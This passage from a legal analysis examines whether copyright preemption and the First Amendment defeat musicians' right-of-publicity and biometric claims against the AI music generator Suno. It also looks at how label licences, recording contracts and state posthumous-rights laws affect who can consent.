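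The ruling helps the Isbell plaintiffs, but only to a limited extent. The judge was deciding only which court should hear the case, and courts resolve doubts about that by sending the case back to state court. He found that Google had not met section 301's first condition, so he did not consider whether the state rights were equivalent to copyright. Google can probably raise preemption again as a defence in state court. Greene also alleges a closer resemblance than the Isbell plaintiffs do in most of their examples.

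### The First Circuit

The First Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Kelley, does not appear to have decided whether copyright law displaces a right of publicity claim. Because this is a question of federal law, she does not have to follow the Seventh Circuit on the Illinois claim or the Ninth Circuit on the California one. She can adopt whichever reasoning she finds more persuasive, as long as it is consistent with what the First Circuit has said about whether copyright law displaces other state claims.

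The leading case is *Data General v. Grumman* (1994). Grumman serviced Data General's computers and obtained copies of Data General's diagnostic software from people bound to keep it confidential. The First Circuit let a trade secret claim stand because the claim depended on the breach of that duty. The court added that proof of a guilty state of mind would not by itself have kept copyright law from displacing a claim about copying.

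In *Santa-Rosa v. Combo Records* (2006), the salsa singer Gilberto Santa Rosa tried to cancel his recording contract. The court held that section 301 displaced his claim because it depended on whether the label could copy and distribute his performances. Suno can cite this decision to show that a musician cannot avoid copyright law by presenting a copyright claim as a different kind of claim. The plaintiffs can answer that Santa Rosa wanted control of his recordings, while they say they are not seeking control of theirs.

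### Applying the tests to Suno

Copyright law could preempt the claims over some of Suno's alleged acts but not others, so Judge Kelley may not be able to accept or reject the preemption argument as a whole.

| Alleged act | Most relevant decisions | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying recordings for training | *Laws*, *Jackson* | Displaced |
| Learning a musician's identifying features from the copies | None close | Uncertain, but at risk |
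| Storing a voiceprint without written consent | *Data General* | Survives if the data really are a voiceprint |
| Producing a convincing vocal imitation | *Midler*, *Waits*, *Greene* | Survives |
| Responding to a name with a song in the musician's genre | *Brown*, *Sinatra* | Survives for the name, not for the style |
| Using a name to advertise | *Downing*, *Toney* | Survives |

#### Extraction

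The extraction theory is the most vulnerable to displacement by copyright law because anything Suno's model captured of Isbell's voice came from copying recordings. Google argues in Chicago that the musicians allege no conduct under the publicity statute "beyond copying sound recordings". Judges have already rejected other state claims based on training. In May 2026 Judge Hellerstein held that copyright law displaced Justice's Tennessee claims against Udio, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Uncharted Labs wins dismissal of two claims in copyright suit* (2026). However, those consumer protection and common-law claims did not concern anyone's identity.

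The plaintiffs reply that the model's weights hold what Isbell's recordings have in common, which no single recording contains. They add that extracting it would be just as wrongful if every recording in the training set were in the public domain or licensed. The public domain example supports their argument, because a singer could object to the use of her identity even if anyone could copy the record.

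The licensing example may hurt the plaintiffs. If a label licensed a singer's recordings for training and she used publicity law to stop Suno from learning how she sings, she would be blocking a use that the copyright owner had approved, as Laws tried to do. The plaintiffs say they do not want to "control, burden, or interfere with" any copyright owner's use of its works. An order barring extraction from licensed recordings would be hard to reconcile with that statement.

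This problem is greater for v6, which Suno says it trained only on licensed music. According to Houghton, the plaintiffs respond that a label's licence does not cover the artist's identity. That may be right as a matter of contract, but it does not settle whether copyright law lets a state give the artist a veto over training. Suno had no licence for its earlier models, so its position there is closer to that of the defendants in *Brown*. But the musician in *Jackson* lost even though the defendant had apparently not licensed the recording.

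#### Voiceprints

Copyright law is less likely to displace the Illinois biometric claim, because it has nothing like the biometric Act's duties of notice and consent. A company could own every recording by a Chicago singer and still violate the Act by measuring her voice without consent.

Google argues that the Chicago musicians gave YouTube a licence to use their recordings, and that their biometric claim would revoke it. Suno can't easily make that argument, since it downloaded audio from YouTube as a third party. It has a better argument because the plaintiffs say the voiceprints are audio tokens. If Suno stored only compressed audio, the claim begins to look like a copyright complaint about an unauthorised copy. The plaintiffs would avoid this problem if Suno had stored a speaker embedding.

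#### Names

The plaintiffs' claims are stronger where they allege that Suno uses names to attract and keep subscribers, because a name is not a work. They contrast this with streaming services, which use a name to help listeners find the musician's own records, and this contrast helps them distinguish *Jackson*.

Roberts put Jackson's name in a track title to identify a song that Jackson had recorded. But Forsyth had not recorded the song that Suno titled "Guy Forsyth", so a claim over that title doesn't interfere with anyone's right to sell Forsyth's music.

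Copyright law is even less likely to displace claims over advertising. Mary J. Blige, whose association with Suno had seemed voluntary, may have such a claim. Klein reports that Suno withdrew an advertisement featuring her after learning that she had not authorised it. She could object to the use of her identity to sell subscriptions without mentioning how Suno trained its model.

The plaintiffs also suggest that Suno's publicity misleads people about which musicians endorse it. Suno and its partners advertise that Warner's and BMG's artists can choose whether to take part, and the plaintiffs say users could infer that every musician whose name works in a prompt has agreed. Preventing that false impression is the kind of separate state interest that was missing in *Jackson*. The inference seems weak, though, because Suno also tells users that it doesn't reference artists.

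### When the song sounds less like the singer

Suppose Suno produces three songs from Isbell's name. Nine out of ten of his fans believe he is singing the first. The second has a different voice, but its phrasing and guitar parts remind three out of ten fans of him. The third is ordinary Americana that nobody connects with him.

A claim over the first song is much like Midler's. A claim over the third looks like an attempt to control a genre, which copyright leaves open to everyone and which the plaintiffs say they do not own. The second song is the hardest case, because its phrasing and guitar parts identify Isbell to some listeners but are also things that musicians learn from each other. In *Waits*, the Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that the jury had separated voice from style. Judge Kelley could not do the same for most of the plaintiffs' examples, because they describe mood, genre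 and instruments more than a voice.

The plaintiffs have made preemption harder to avoid by insisting that Suno is liable even where its songs fall short of the musician's talent. That position lets them include many more musicians, but it gives up the fact that best distinguishes their case from one about style. They can still base their claim on the use of the musician's name. One test of that claim is whether they would still object if users typed "4471" instead of "Jason Isbell" and got the same Americana song. If so, they are objecting to the style. If not, their claim concerns the name and should survive preemption, but they must then show that Suno, and not its customer, used the name commercially.

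Instrumentalists have a weaker case than singers. The plaintiffs say that a player's recognisable sound identifies the person "no less than a voice does", and give the example of the jazz composer Maria Schneider, whose orchestra's name, used as a prompt, produced lush pieces for large ensemble. Courts have protected voices partly because they are so personal, but the sound of Schneider's orchestra comes largely from her writing and arranging, which copyright covers. Eduardo Calle's saxophone tone is more personal than an arrangement, but a court could still regard it as a way of playing that other saxophonists may copy.

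### Does section 114(b) make soundalikes lawful?

Section 114(b), which excludes imitations from the copyright in a recording, could support either side. On Suno's reading, Congress decided that people should be free to make soundalikes. A state that forbids them would override that decision, just as Florida's limits on copying boat hulls conflicted with federal patent law. On the plaintiffs' reading, Congress decided only what a recording's owner may control and left everything else to other law.

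The wording of section 114 favours the plaintiffs. The section limits the rights of "the owner of copyright in a sound recording" and gives nobody a right to imitate. The House committee likewise wrote that imitation would not be copyright infringement, not that it would be lawful for all purposes. The defendants in *Waits* relied on section 114, but the Ninth Circuit held that it did not displace Waits's claim. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) let the publicity claim in *Lehrman v. Lovo* proceed and wrote that New York's publicity provisions, unlike copyright law, are "tailored to balance the unique interests at stake".

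Suno's reading becomes more persuasive as the state right gets broader. Suppose a human Elvis impersonator records an album of Presley's songs under compulsory licences, with his own name on the cover. Federal law lets him make the recordings and adapt the arrangements to his style. If Tennessee could ban the album because his voice sounds too much like Presley's, the state would take away much of what the licence allows. *Midler* and *Waits* do not create that conflict, because both involved advertisements, and singers can make covers without putting them in commercials.

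The Presley estate would therefore have a harder time than Isbell arguing that copyright law does not displace its claim if it relies on Tennessee's ban on making a simulated voice available, which does not require an advertisement. A judge could avoid much of the conflict with copyright law by applying the ban only to recordings that people would mistake for Presley. Congress could remove the conflict by passing the NO FAKES Act, since section 301 displaces only state law. But the bill covers highly realistic replicas, so it would not help a musician if using their name in a prompt produces only a song in the right genre.

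## Whether free speech protects naming and imitating an artist

Congress could end the preemption dispute by passing the NO FAKES Act, but it could not take away a defence based on the First Amendment. The amendment limits courts as well as legislatures, because a judge who awards damages over someone's speech is using state power to punish it. Suno raised this defence in the November motion and will have to raise it again now that the plaintiffs have replaced their complaint.

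### The producer's request

Suno's lawyers wrote that there is "nothing unlawful" about using a musician's name to describe a sound. Klein reports that they compared a prompt to a producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". A name is often the shortest accurate description of a sound, and the producer is free to use one this way, as is a critic who calls a new singer the next Jason Isbell.

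Courts have accepted similar reasoning even when someone was making money from the name. In 1992, New Kids on the Block lost a case against two newspapers that had charged callers to vote in telephone polls on which member of the band was the most popular. The Ninth Circuit observed that saying "Chicago Bulls" is far simpler than describing a professional basketball team from Chicago. But that ruling was mainly about trademarks, and the newspapers were asking about the band itself, whereas someone who types Isbell's name into Suno wants music that Isbell did not make.

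In the *Class Action Complaint*, filed two months before the motion, Isbell and his co-plaintiffs argue that the name is a working part of a product Suno sells. They do not object to the producer's remark. They add that "Suno's own conduct occurs upstream", meaning that Suno built and sold the response to the name before any customer had anything to express.

*Midler* limits what the producer example proves. Ford's advertising agency was free to ask Ula Hedwig to sound like Bette Midler, but it was still liable for the resulting commercial. Similarly, a customer's freedom to ask for an Isbell vibe does not settle whether Suno may sell the output.

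The plaintiffs' point about a paid product isn't decisive either, because speech can be protected even when it is sold. In *C.B.C. v. Major League Baseball* (2007), a company charged customers to assemble fantasy teams of real players, a product that could not work without the players' names. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the Midwest, still held that the First Amendment outweighed the players' publicity rights, since their names and statistics were already public. Suno can cite that decision to defend its use of names, but C.B.C. did not imitate the players' performances.

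Suno says its filter turns artists' names into general descriptions. If it does, a name works much like the producer's remark to a studio band, as a request for a certain kind of music. The comparison doesn't hold if a name gets past the filter and leads Suno to imitate the artist's voice.

### Whose speech is at stake

A user who types only "Jason Isbell" has expressed very little. The plaintiffs say such a prompt involves no "intervening creative contribution" from the user. But another user might write lyrics about her father's death and ask for a gravelly voice to sing them. That song is largely her speech, and a rule that kept Suno from producing it would restrict her as well as the company.

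Suno could also claim the songs as its own speech. The Supreme Court has held that video games are protected speech, but a game's designers decide what its characters look like and do, while Suno's engineers did not choose the words or notes of "Paper Bell". Claiming the songs would also make it harder for Suno to argue in the copyright cases, as it may want to, that a user who pasted in a famous lyric did the copying.

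A third possibility is that the output is nobody's speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She did let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. Suno could likewise rely on its listeners' rights, whoever the speaker is.

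In August 2025, Judge John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, struck down under the First Amendment a California law against deceptive AI content about elections. The law had been challenged by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement using an AI imitation of her voice. Kohls was obviously the speaker, and he used the imitation to comment on Harris. A person who uses Suno to mock Isbell would be in a similar position, but someone who types only Isbell's name into Suno would not.

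Neither ruling binds Judge Kelley, and neither helps Suno much with training, because training has no audience. The plaintiffs ask the court to consider the First Amendment separately for extracting musicians' features, storing them, encoding them in the model and selling the finished service. Only the last produces anything a listener hears. Suno could argue that gathering information is a necessary step towards speech. Clearview AI argued this about its face scans, and in 2021 a state judge in Chicago agreed that the First Amendment gave the scanning some protection, but held that the Illinois biometric Act was a justified restriction.

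### *Zacchini*, *Comedy III* and the video game cases

The US Supreme Court has decided only one right of publicity case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977). Hugo Zacchini performed as a human cannonball at an Ohio county fair in 1972. A television reporter filmed the act against his wishes, and the station showed all 15 seconds of it on the news. The Court held by five votes to four that the First Amendment did not entitle the station to broadcast his entire act without paying him, though the station remained free to report that he had performed. The majority reasoned that people who had seen the act on television would be less willing to pay to see it at the fair.

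Most disputes involve less than an entire act, so lower courts have developed other tests. The best known comes from *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), a California Supreme Court case about an artist who sold T-shirts and prints of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The court asked whether a celebrity's likeness is raw material for something new or the "very sum and substance" of the work. A work that is mainly the artist's own expression is transformative, and the First Amendment protects it. In close cases, courts can also ask whether the work sells mainly because of the celebrity's fame. The court ruled against Saderup because his drawing was skilful but conventional.

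Two appeals courts applied this test to Electronic Arts' college football games in 2013. The games left players' names off the jerseys but gave each virtual player the number, build and home state of a real one. Ryan Hart, a former Rutgers quarterback, won in the Third Circuit, and Sam Keller, who had played for Arizona State and Nebraska, won in the Ninth. Both courts reasoned that the games showed the men doing what had made them famous.

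Electronic Arts' customers could alter a player's appearance, but the Third Circuit did not think that made the likeness transformative. It reasoned that otherwise a company could copy anyone and protect itself by adding an editing tool. In Keller's case, customers could also upload the players' names, which the game left out. Isbell's lawyers can use both decisions against the argument that Suno merely gives people a tool. Both courts were divided, however, and the dissenting judges would have considered the creativity of the whole game, in which any one player was a small part.

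Two earlier California decisions involved musicians. In *Kirby v. Sega* (2006), the singer of Deee-Lite sued over a dancing space reporter whose clothes and catchphrase resembled hers. She lost because the character differed enough from her. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), the band won a ruling over the game *Band Hero*, which let players make exact likenesses of the band's members perform songs the members had never agreed to. The court reasoned that having the likenesses perform new songs did not transform them, since the band was known for performing songs.

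The First Circuit does not appear to have adopted the transformative use test, so Judge Kelley may have to choose which test to apply. Her choice will be narrower for advertising, which receives weaker protection than songs or games. A state may ban misleading advertisements outright, and it may restrict truthful ones if it has a good enough reason.

### A name in the prompt box

If a user types "Jason Isbell" and receives ordinary Americana, Suno has a good defence under each of these approaches. Suno has not taken Isbell's act, and the song contains no likeness of him that a court could find untransformed. A private request is not an advertisement, although a free preview that prompts the user to subscribe comes closer to one.

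Suno's use of an artist's name is harder to defend when the name is a song's title. In 2003 the Sixth Circuit let Rosa Parks pursue a claim against the rap duo OutKast over their song "Rosa Parks", which was not about her but repeated a line about moving to the back of the bus. The court thought a jury could find that her name had no artistic connection to the song and was used to attract buyers. The song called "Guy Forsyth" seems open to the same objection, since Suno's system apparently just reused the prompt as the title.

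Some other songs are more clearly connected to the artist's name. In the song made from "The Chicks", a singer repeats "Chicks, chicks, you got me humming", and one made from a spaced version of Héctor Lavoe's name begins with a man shouting his name. Suno could defend these as songs about the musicians. But the plaintiffs cite the Lavoe song as proof that the system recognised him, so Suno would concede part of their case by relying on its lyrics.

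### A song in an imitated voice

The transformative use test could become a growing problem for Suno as its models imitate voices more closely, as the plaintiffs' experiments with Tom Waits's name suggest. When they typed his name with spaces between the letters, the older v4.5 model produced "Gravel in Your Coffee" and v5.5 produced "Tin Cup Psalm", which they describe as "a marked jump in vocal fidelity". If a court considers only the voice, each such improvement leaves less in it that is Suno's or the user's own.

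A court that looked at the whole song might reach the opposite result. "Tin Cup Psalm" has new words and music, and Suno can argue that the voice is only one of its ingredients, as the dissenting judges argued about the football players. *No Doubt* is the best answer to this argument, because new songs did not protect *Band Hero*. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the voice is close enough to count as a likeness. "Paper Bell", which might only remind people of Isbell, has more in common with the space reporter in *Kirby*.

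*Zacchini* fits less neatly because Isbell never performed "Paper Bell", so Suno cannot have taken his entire act. However, the Supreme Court was also concerned about substitutes for a performer's paid work, and the plaintiffs accuse Suno of flooding the market with them. Similarly, in 1981 a federal judge in New Jersey thought Elvis Presley's estate was likely to win its publicity claim over an impersonator's stage show because the show was mostly imitation, with little creative content of its own. The First Amendment would give much stronger protection to a song that used a Presley-like voice to ridicule him.

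Judge Kelley could avoid some of these constitutional questions by applying exemptions in the states' own laws. The Illinois publicity statute exempts works that portray or impersonate someone, including musical works, unless the work is an advertisement. The plaintiffs say no exemption applies and specifically mention news and public affairs, but they do not address musical works. They might answer that they are suing over a service rather than a song. That answer fits their claim about names better than a claim about one convincing imitation.

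How a song is used after Suno delivers it can also change its free speech protection. If a restaurant chain broadcast the Popeyes jingle that the plaintiffs made with a Chicks-like voice, the jingle would become an advertisement and receive weaker protection.

### Suno's marketing

Suno's free speech defence is weakest when it uses a musician's identity to sell subscriptions. *Zacchini* has little bearing on an advertisement that contains no performance, and advertisers have rarely won under the transformative use test. Samsung argued that its robot was a parody of Vanna White, but the Ninth Circuit rejected this defence because the advertisement's purpose was to sell video recorders. The Mary J. Blige advertisement that Suno withdrew would have been similarly hard to defend.

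An advertisement can be commercial speech even if it does not offer a particular product. In *Jordan v. Jewel Food Stores* (2014), a supermarket chain received a free page in a commemorative issue of *Sports Illustrated* in return for stocking the issue. The chain used the page to congratulate Michael Jordan on entering the Basketball Hall of Fame, and included its logo and slogan but no groceries. The Seventh Circuit held that the page was commercial speech because it promoted the stores by associating them with Jordan. A Suno post congratulating Isbell on an award could also be commercial speech.

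The tutorials are a harder case. A presenter who explains how to get a Bieber-like voice is teaching people to use software, which is ordinary protected speech when nobody pays for it. The commission on subscriptions makes the video look more like advertising. A court would have to decide whether the teaching or the advertising predominates, and if it treated the video as advertising, the plaintiffs would still need to connect the video to Suno.

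Marketing can also weaken the defence of the songs themselves. The law firm Fredrikson (2025) quotes descriptions of Lovo's service as able to "clone to perfection" specific speakers' voices. A company that sells exact copies would find it hard to argue that it transforms what it copies. Suno has been more careful and describes its goal as original music, though the plaintiffs call this "public deniability".

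### Where free speech and fair use lead to different results

Courts seldom consider a separate First Amendment defence to copyright claims, because the Supreme Court regards fair use as one of copyright law's own protections for speech. Publicity law has no equivalent of fair use that applies in every state. The California Supreme Court borrowed the idea of transformation from fair use but declined to adopt the rest of the doctrine.

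The word "transformative" now means different things in the two defences. In *Comedy III*, the court mentioned Andy Warhol's celebrity portraits as works that might be transformative enough to defeat a claim by the person portrayed. But in 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of the photographer whose picture Warhol had used for his portraits of Prince, and it based its decision on the portraits' purpose. A Warhol portrait could therefore be protected against a claim by the person portrayed but not against one by the photographer.

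Suno faces the same split, because a song can be new compared with earlier songs and still imitate a singer. The probable results below assume that Suno, not the user, is responsible for what the song contains.

| Use | Fair use against a copyright claim | Free speech against an identity claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training on recordings | Possible; courts disagree | Weak, because there is no audience |
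| Ordinary Americana from Isbell's name | Not needed | Strong |
| New song in a voice that listeners take for Presley's | Not needed for the song | Uncertain; depends on whether the court considers the voice or the whole song |
| The chorus of "Lose Yourself" in an unfamiliar voice | Weak | Not needed |
| Advertisement using a musician's name and new music | Not needed | Weak |

Suno's best argument that training is fair use is that nobody hears the copies, but this also makes it hard to describe training as speech. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno argues none of the millions of tracks made on its platform* reports that Suno emphasised the *Bartz* ruling in its August 2025 filing against Anthony Justice and noted that it came nine days after he sued. Even if Judge Saylor follows *Bartz*, his ruling would excuse the copying of recordings without deciding whether Suno may imitate the people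 on them.

Some songs would need a defence against both a copyright claim and a voice claim. If a user had a Presley-like voice sing a mocking version of "Don't Be Cruel", the publisher could sue over the tune and Presley's estate could sue over the voice. A parody that made fun of both the song and Presley would have a good defence to each claim. If the user kept the tune and the voice but wrote new lyrics about a birthday party, both defences would be much weaker.

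## Who can consent, and what a label's licence covers

Fair use and free speech are defences for a company that acted without permission. Since November 2025, Suno has been buying permission from record companies, which ends their copyright claims over the music they license. That permission ends a musician's identity claim only if the record company also controls the musician's name and voice.

If a label owns a singer's recordings and licenses them to Suno for training, the label can no longer object to the copies. The singer never could, because she did not own the recordings. If Suno then sells songs in an imitation of her voice, the licence does not affect her claim over her voice, unless she had given the label power to consent for her. Isbell and his co-plaintiffs write in the *Class Action Complaint* that musicians who license their identities typically do so for merchandise they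 control.

### Suno's deals with Warner, BMG and Believe

Warner licensed Suno in the 25 November 2025 agreement that settled its lawsuit. In *A new chapter in music creation*, Shulman promised AI-generated music that draws on the names, likenesses, voices and songs of Warner artists, but only those "who opt in". Warner promised its artists "full control" over such uses, but MusicRadar's *Artists and songwriters will have full control* points out that Warner did not name anyone who had agreed to them.

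Both promises concern the songs that users generate. The label seems to decide which recordings are used for training. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* (2026) that Warner "figured out which music to hand over". A Warner singer may therefore be able to keep her name off a Suno product but not to keep her recordings out of the model.

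BMG signed with Suno in August 2026, according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*. Believe, which distributes music for independent artists and labels, followed on 8 September, five months after blocking the distribution of songs made with Suno. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that the Believe deal covers "participating" artists. Musicians who own their recordings would license their copyright by taking part, but not necessarily the use of their voices.

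Suno has not yet launched the products that artists can opt into. Brody calls them the second phase of the partnerships, though the singer Ali Gatie already lets fans change the lyrics and production of his songs on Suno. The plans give Isbell's lawyers a useful argument, because Suno intends to pay some artists for their names and voices while, the lawyers say, it takes those of other artists without paying. Suno can answer that a product sold under an artist's name needs consent but a general music generator does not.

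### Udio's opt-in

Since settling Universal's lawsuit in October 2025, Udio has signed licences with Universal, Warner, the independent labels' agency Merlin and the publisher Kobalt. The *Class Action Complaint* quotes a description of Udio's planned service, which will let users make remixes, covers and new songs with the voices of artists who "opt in", and will credit and pay those artists. Isbell's lawyers cite this as proof that a competitor has tried to license what Suno took. It is stronger evidence that such licences have a price than that Udio has always obtained them, since independent musicians are suing Udio in Chicago over its earlier models.

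An artist would also be agreeing to different uses on Udio and Suno. Udio does not let users take songs off its platform, while Suno lets paying subscribers download a limited number each month and release them. Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, has argued for "open studios, not walled gardens". An artist might accept a fan's remix that stays on Udio but refuse one that the fan can sell on Spotify. Consent covers only the use a person agreed to, so L'Oréal went beyond June Toney's consent when it kept her photograph on its packaging for longer than she had agreed.

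### What v6 learned from, and what it does with names

Suno released v6 on 9 September 2026 and retired its earlier models the same day. Houghton writes that Suno claims to have used only licensed music, but Brody told Axios that Suno trained v6 on licensed Warner music and user data, and also drew on what it had learned from its earlier models. Suno was only then adding music from BMG and Believe. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that none of the training data came from Universal or Sony.

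The plaintiffs then entered the name of every musician from their first complaint into v6. *수노 상대 Jason Isbell 집단소송, 원고 4명서 20명으로…기각 신청도 불발* (송, 2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs, the model accepted them all. They also tried individual members of The Chicks. Emily Strayer, the band's banjo player, got a song with a banjo, and Martie Maguire, its fiddle player, got one that Suno called "Fiddle Dance". The same tests produced the accordion song for Franz Nicolay and the trombone salsa for Willie Colón. The plaintiffs had typed Colón's name without its accent, but some of the lyrics included the accent.

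An accent, like the white glove in the Michael Jackson results, can't be heard on a recording, so Suno's system must have taken it from text. The banjo and the fiddle also suggest a text source, since the records are credited to the band and any short biography lists who plays what. These results are good evidence that Suno's current product still responds to who a musician is, but weak evidence that v6 trained on the musicians' recordings.

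Brody says Suno still blocks prompts for a known artist's likeness. That may be true if he counts replacing a name with a description as blocking, but a user who types a name would still receive a song chosen to suit it.

### Imitating a singer without her recordings

Even a convincing imitation of a singer's voice would not prove that Suno had copied the singer's records. A model trained on many singers learns how voices vary, and it can produce combinations of traits that none of those singers has. Suppose one licensed singer has an average pitch of 110 hertz and scores 2 out of 10 for roughness, and another has a pitch of 150 hertz and scores 6. A third man, whose recordings were not in the training data, sings at 130 hertz and scores 4. He is halfway between them, so the model could produce something like his voice from a good description. Real voices differ in far more than two ways,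 so this is more likely to work for an ordinary voice than for one like Tom Waits's.

The licensed recordings may also include the singer, or the people she learned from. A Sony artist can sing a guest verse on a Warner album. Isbell grew up around the session players of Muscle Shoals, Alabama. The *Class Action Complaint* mentions that Aretha Franklin and Wilson Pickett made some of their hits there. Those hits came out on Atlantic, a Warner label. A model trained on Warner's catalogue could therefore learn part of Isbell's style from the same records he did.

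Another possibility is user data. According to Music Business Worldwide, Suno says these data are preferences, not uploaded audio. It makes two versions of each song and records which one the user liked better. Suppose a thousand people typed "The Chicks" into v5.5 and 800 of them preferred the version with closer harmonies. If Suno kept the prompts with the choices, it could train v6 to associate the name with close harmonies without using any of the band's recordings. That might transfer an arrangement to v6, but probably not a particular person's voice.

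Suno's terms of service also allow it to train on what users submit and on the songs its models generate. If it trained v6 on songs from its older models, the new model could inherit much more from unlicensed recordings. Campbell reports that Universal and Sony allege Suno used an indirect route like this. Suno's statement about preference data amounts to a denial.

### What each side would have to prove about v6

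To support the claim that Suno sells a response to musicians' names, the plaintiffs need to show that Suno, and not just its customer, uses the names commercially. They do not need to show what Suno trained v6 on. A training licence is not a defence to this claim unless it also covers names.

The claim that Suno extracted their identities is different, because the plaintiffs must show that v6 contains something taken from them. Two of the November plaintiffs would face different obstacles. The Chicks' albums came out on Sony labels. If Suno is right that v6 used nothing from Sony, the band may have no extraction claim over v6, though it would keep its claims over its name and over earlier models. Sam Moore's best-known recording, Sam & Dave's "Soul Man", belongs to Atlantic. If Warner gave it to Suno, Suno had permission to copy it, and his widow's claim would depend on whether that permission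 extended to his voice.

Suno could settle much of this by producing the list of recordings Warner supplied. If it relies on consent, Suno also needs agreements in which the musician grants permission to the label and the label grants it to Suno.

### Name and likeness clauses in recording contracts

Suno may find the first of those agreements in the musicians' own contracts. Recording contracts commonly let a label use an artist's name, likeness and biography, because the label usually has to name the artist to sell a record. Under broader "360 deals", a label may also control merchandise or take a share of the revenue from it.

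50 Cent lost in the trial court partly because of such a clause. The judge found that his recording contract had already transferred the publicity rights he was asserting in the recording of "In Da Club". The Second Circuit later held that copyright law displaced his claim, and did not rely on the contract. A musician with a similar contract could lose even if the label had never licensed Suno, because the musician could no longer enforce the right.

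A clause's scope depends mainly on what it is tied to. A typical clause covers use of the name in connection with recordings made under the contract, and a new song from Suno isn't one of those. Courts have read labels' rights in the recordings themselves broadly. In *Greenfield v. Philles Records* (2002), New York's highest court held that the Ronettes' 1963 contract let Phil Spector's company license "Be My Baby" for films, although it did not mention films. That ruling would help a label that licensed old recordings for AI training, but would not obviously help one that licensed Ronnie Spector's voice for songs she never sang.

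In *Facenda v. N.F.L. Films* (2008), a broad permission to use a voice did not cover every use. John Facenda, who narrated football documentaries, had let NFL Films use recordings of his voice however it saw fit, except to endorse a product. The company used them in a television programme about a new video game. The Third Circuit upheld a ruling for his estate under Pennsylvania's publicity statute, even though NFL Films owned the recordings.

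A label could probably authorise an AI voice if the artist had clearly agreed to one, for instance in a contract letting the label "create and license new vocal performances simulating the Artist's voice". Since 2025, however, California courts may not enforce a clause that lets a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person if the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. New York has a similar law, and both protect new artists who sign standard contracts without a lawyer better than stars whose lawyers review theirs.

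CMS (2025) describes a deal in which Suno trains on content Warner licenses but offers users the voices only of artists who choose to take part. Warner would not have needed the artists' consent if it already controlled their voices. The deal therefore suggests that Warner doubts its older contracts cover voices, or that it does not want to test those contracts against its own artists.

The contracts matter less for the models Suno released before the deals. It released v4.5 in May 2025 and v5 that September, before any major label had licensed Suno, so it cannot claim a major label's consent to either model. A label's signature also gives Suno little protection under the Illinois biometric law, which requires written notice and a release from the singer or her authorised representative.

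### The musicians' union and the licensing money

Even when a label is allowed to license recordings, the musicians on them may be entitled to a share of the income. The American Federation of Musicians, a union with 70,000 members, sued Universal and Warner in New York on 5 June 2026. Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing* (2026) reports the union's allegation that the labels broke their collective agreement by licensing recordings to AI companies without paying the musicians on them. The union quotes the labels' own 2024 complaint that Suno and Udio were "replacing the work of human artists". Only Warner's licence matters for Suno, since Universal is still suing it.

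Suno's partners receive part of its revenue under their deals and decide how to distribute it. Neither Warner nor BMG has disclosed how much individual creators will get, according to MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music*. The union is asking for money under a contract, so a win would not give a session guitarist the power to refuse AI training. Accepting the money also would not mean he had agreed to let Suno use his name.

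### Musicians who own no recordings

Eduardo Calle has played on more than 1,700 albums and about 10,000 singles, by his lawyers' count. A session player usually owns no share of the copyright in such records, so Calle could not sue Suno for copying a Gloria Estefan album even if he played saxophone on it, but he can sue over the use of his name. A singer who sold her recordings to a label decades ago is in the same position.

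Interspace Music's *Jason Isbell Leads Proposed Class Action Against Suno* quotes the plaintiffs' argument that a musician need not "be a superstar to have their identity appropriated". But the plaintiffs' focus on names leaves out many of the people with the least protection. The Muscle Shoals players whom the complaint praises went largely uncredited. If nobody attached a guitarist's name to the recordings, typing it into Suno is unlikely to produce anything like his playing, and he has neither a copyright claim nor much of an identity claim.

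Tennessee's ELVIS Act lets a record company sue to enforce the rights of an artist it has under exclusive contract, which helps artists who have less money than their label. Universal and Sony have so far brought only copyright and circumvention claims against Suno.

### Why it matters where the plaintiffs live

Courts often apply the publicity law of the state where the musician lives. As a Tennessee resident, Isbell therefore has an obvious claim under Tennessee law and a doubtful one under Michigan law. Suno raised this residency objection against the four original plaintiffs and also applied it to the Illinois biometric claim. It asked Judge Kelley to dismiss that claim or, failing that, to pause it until Woulard's case in Illinois was over.

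The objection was weaker than it looks, because the First Circuit sometimes lets plaintiffs represent class members from other states. In *In re Asacol* (2018), a case about the price of a drug for ulcerative colitis, it allowed this where success under one state's law would more or less dictate success under another's. The Isbell plaintiffs' claim that Illinois, California and several other jurisdictions have essentially the same requirements fits that rule. But the same decision could hurt them later, because the court rejected the class after finding that about a tenth of the buyers had suffered no injury and that identifying them would have required individual inquiries. Thousands of musicians with different recording contracts could raise the same problem.

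Adding residents of ten more states makes most of this unnecessary. 송 identifies the Illinois resident as Ike Reilly, who says he recorded vocals in the state. He belongs to the proposed biometric class and can point to those sessions, but he must still show that Suno's conduct took place mainly in Illinois. None of the new plaintiffs is listed as living in Puerto Rico, so the claim under Puerto Rico law may still depend on *Asacol*.

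### Rights after death

Suno also objected that nobody in the case represented a dead musician, although the complaint used several as examples. The plaintiffs added Julia Colón Craig, whose husband Willie Colón died in February 2026, and Joyce Moore, whose husband Sam died in January 2025. Whether either widow has a claim depends largely on where her husband lived when he died, because the laws in the case differ widely in how they treat the dead.

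| Law | How long the right lasts after death |
|---|---|
| Tennessee | 10 years, then until two years pass without commercial use |
| Illinois | 50 years |
| Texas | 50 years |
| Florida | 40 years |
| New York | 40 years, for residents who died on or after 29 May 2021 |
| Pennsylvania | 30 years |
| Puerto Rico | 25 years |
| California common law | Ends at death |
| Massachusetts | The statute provides no such right |

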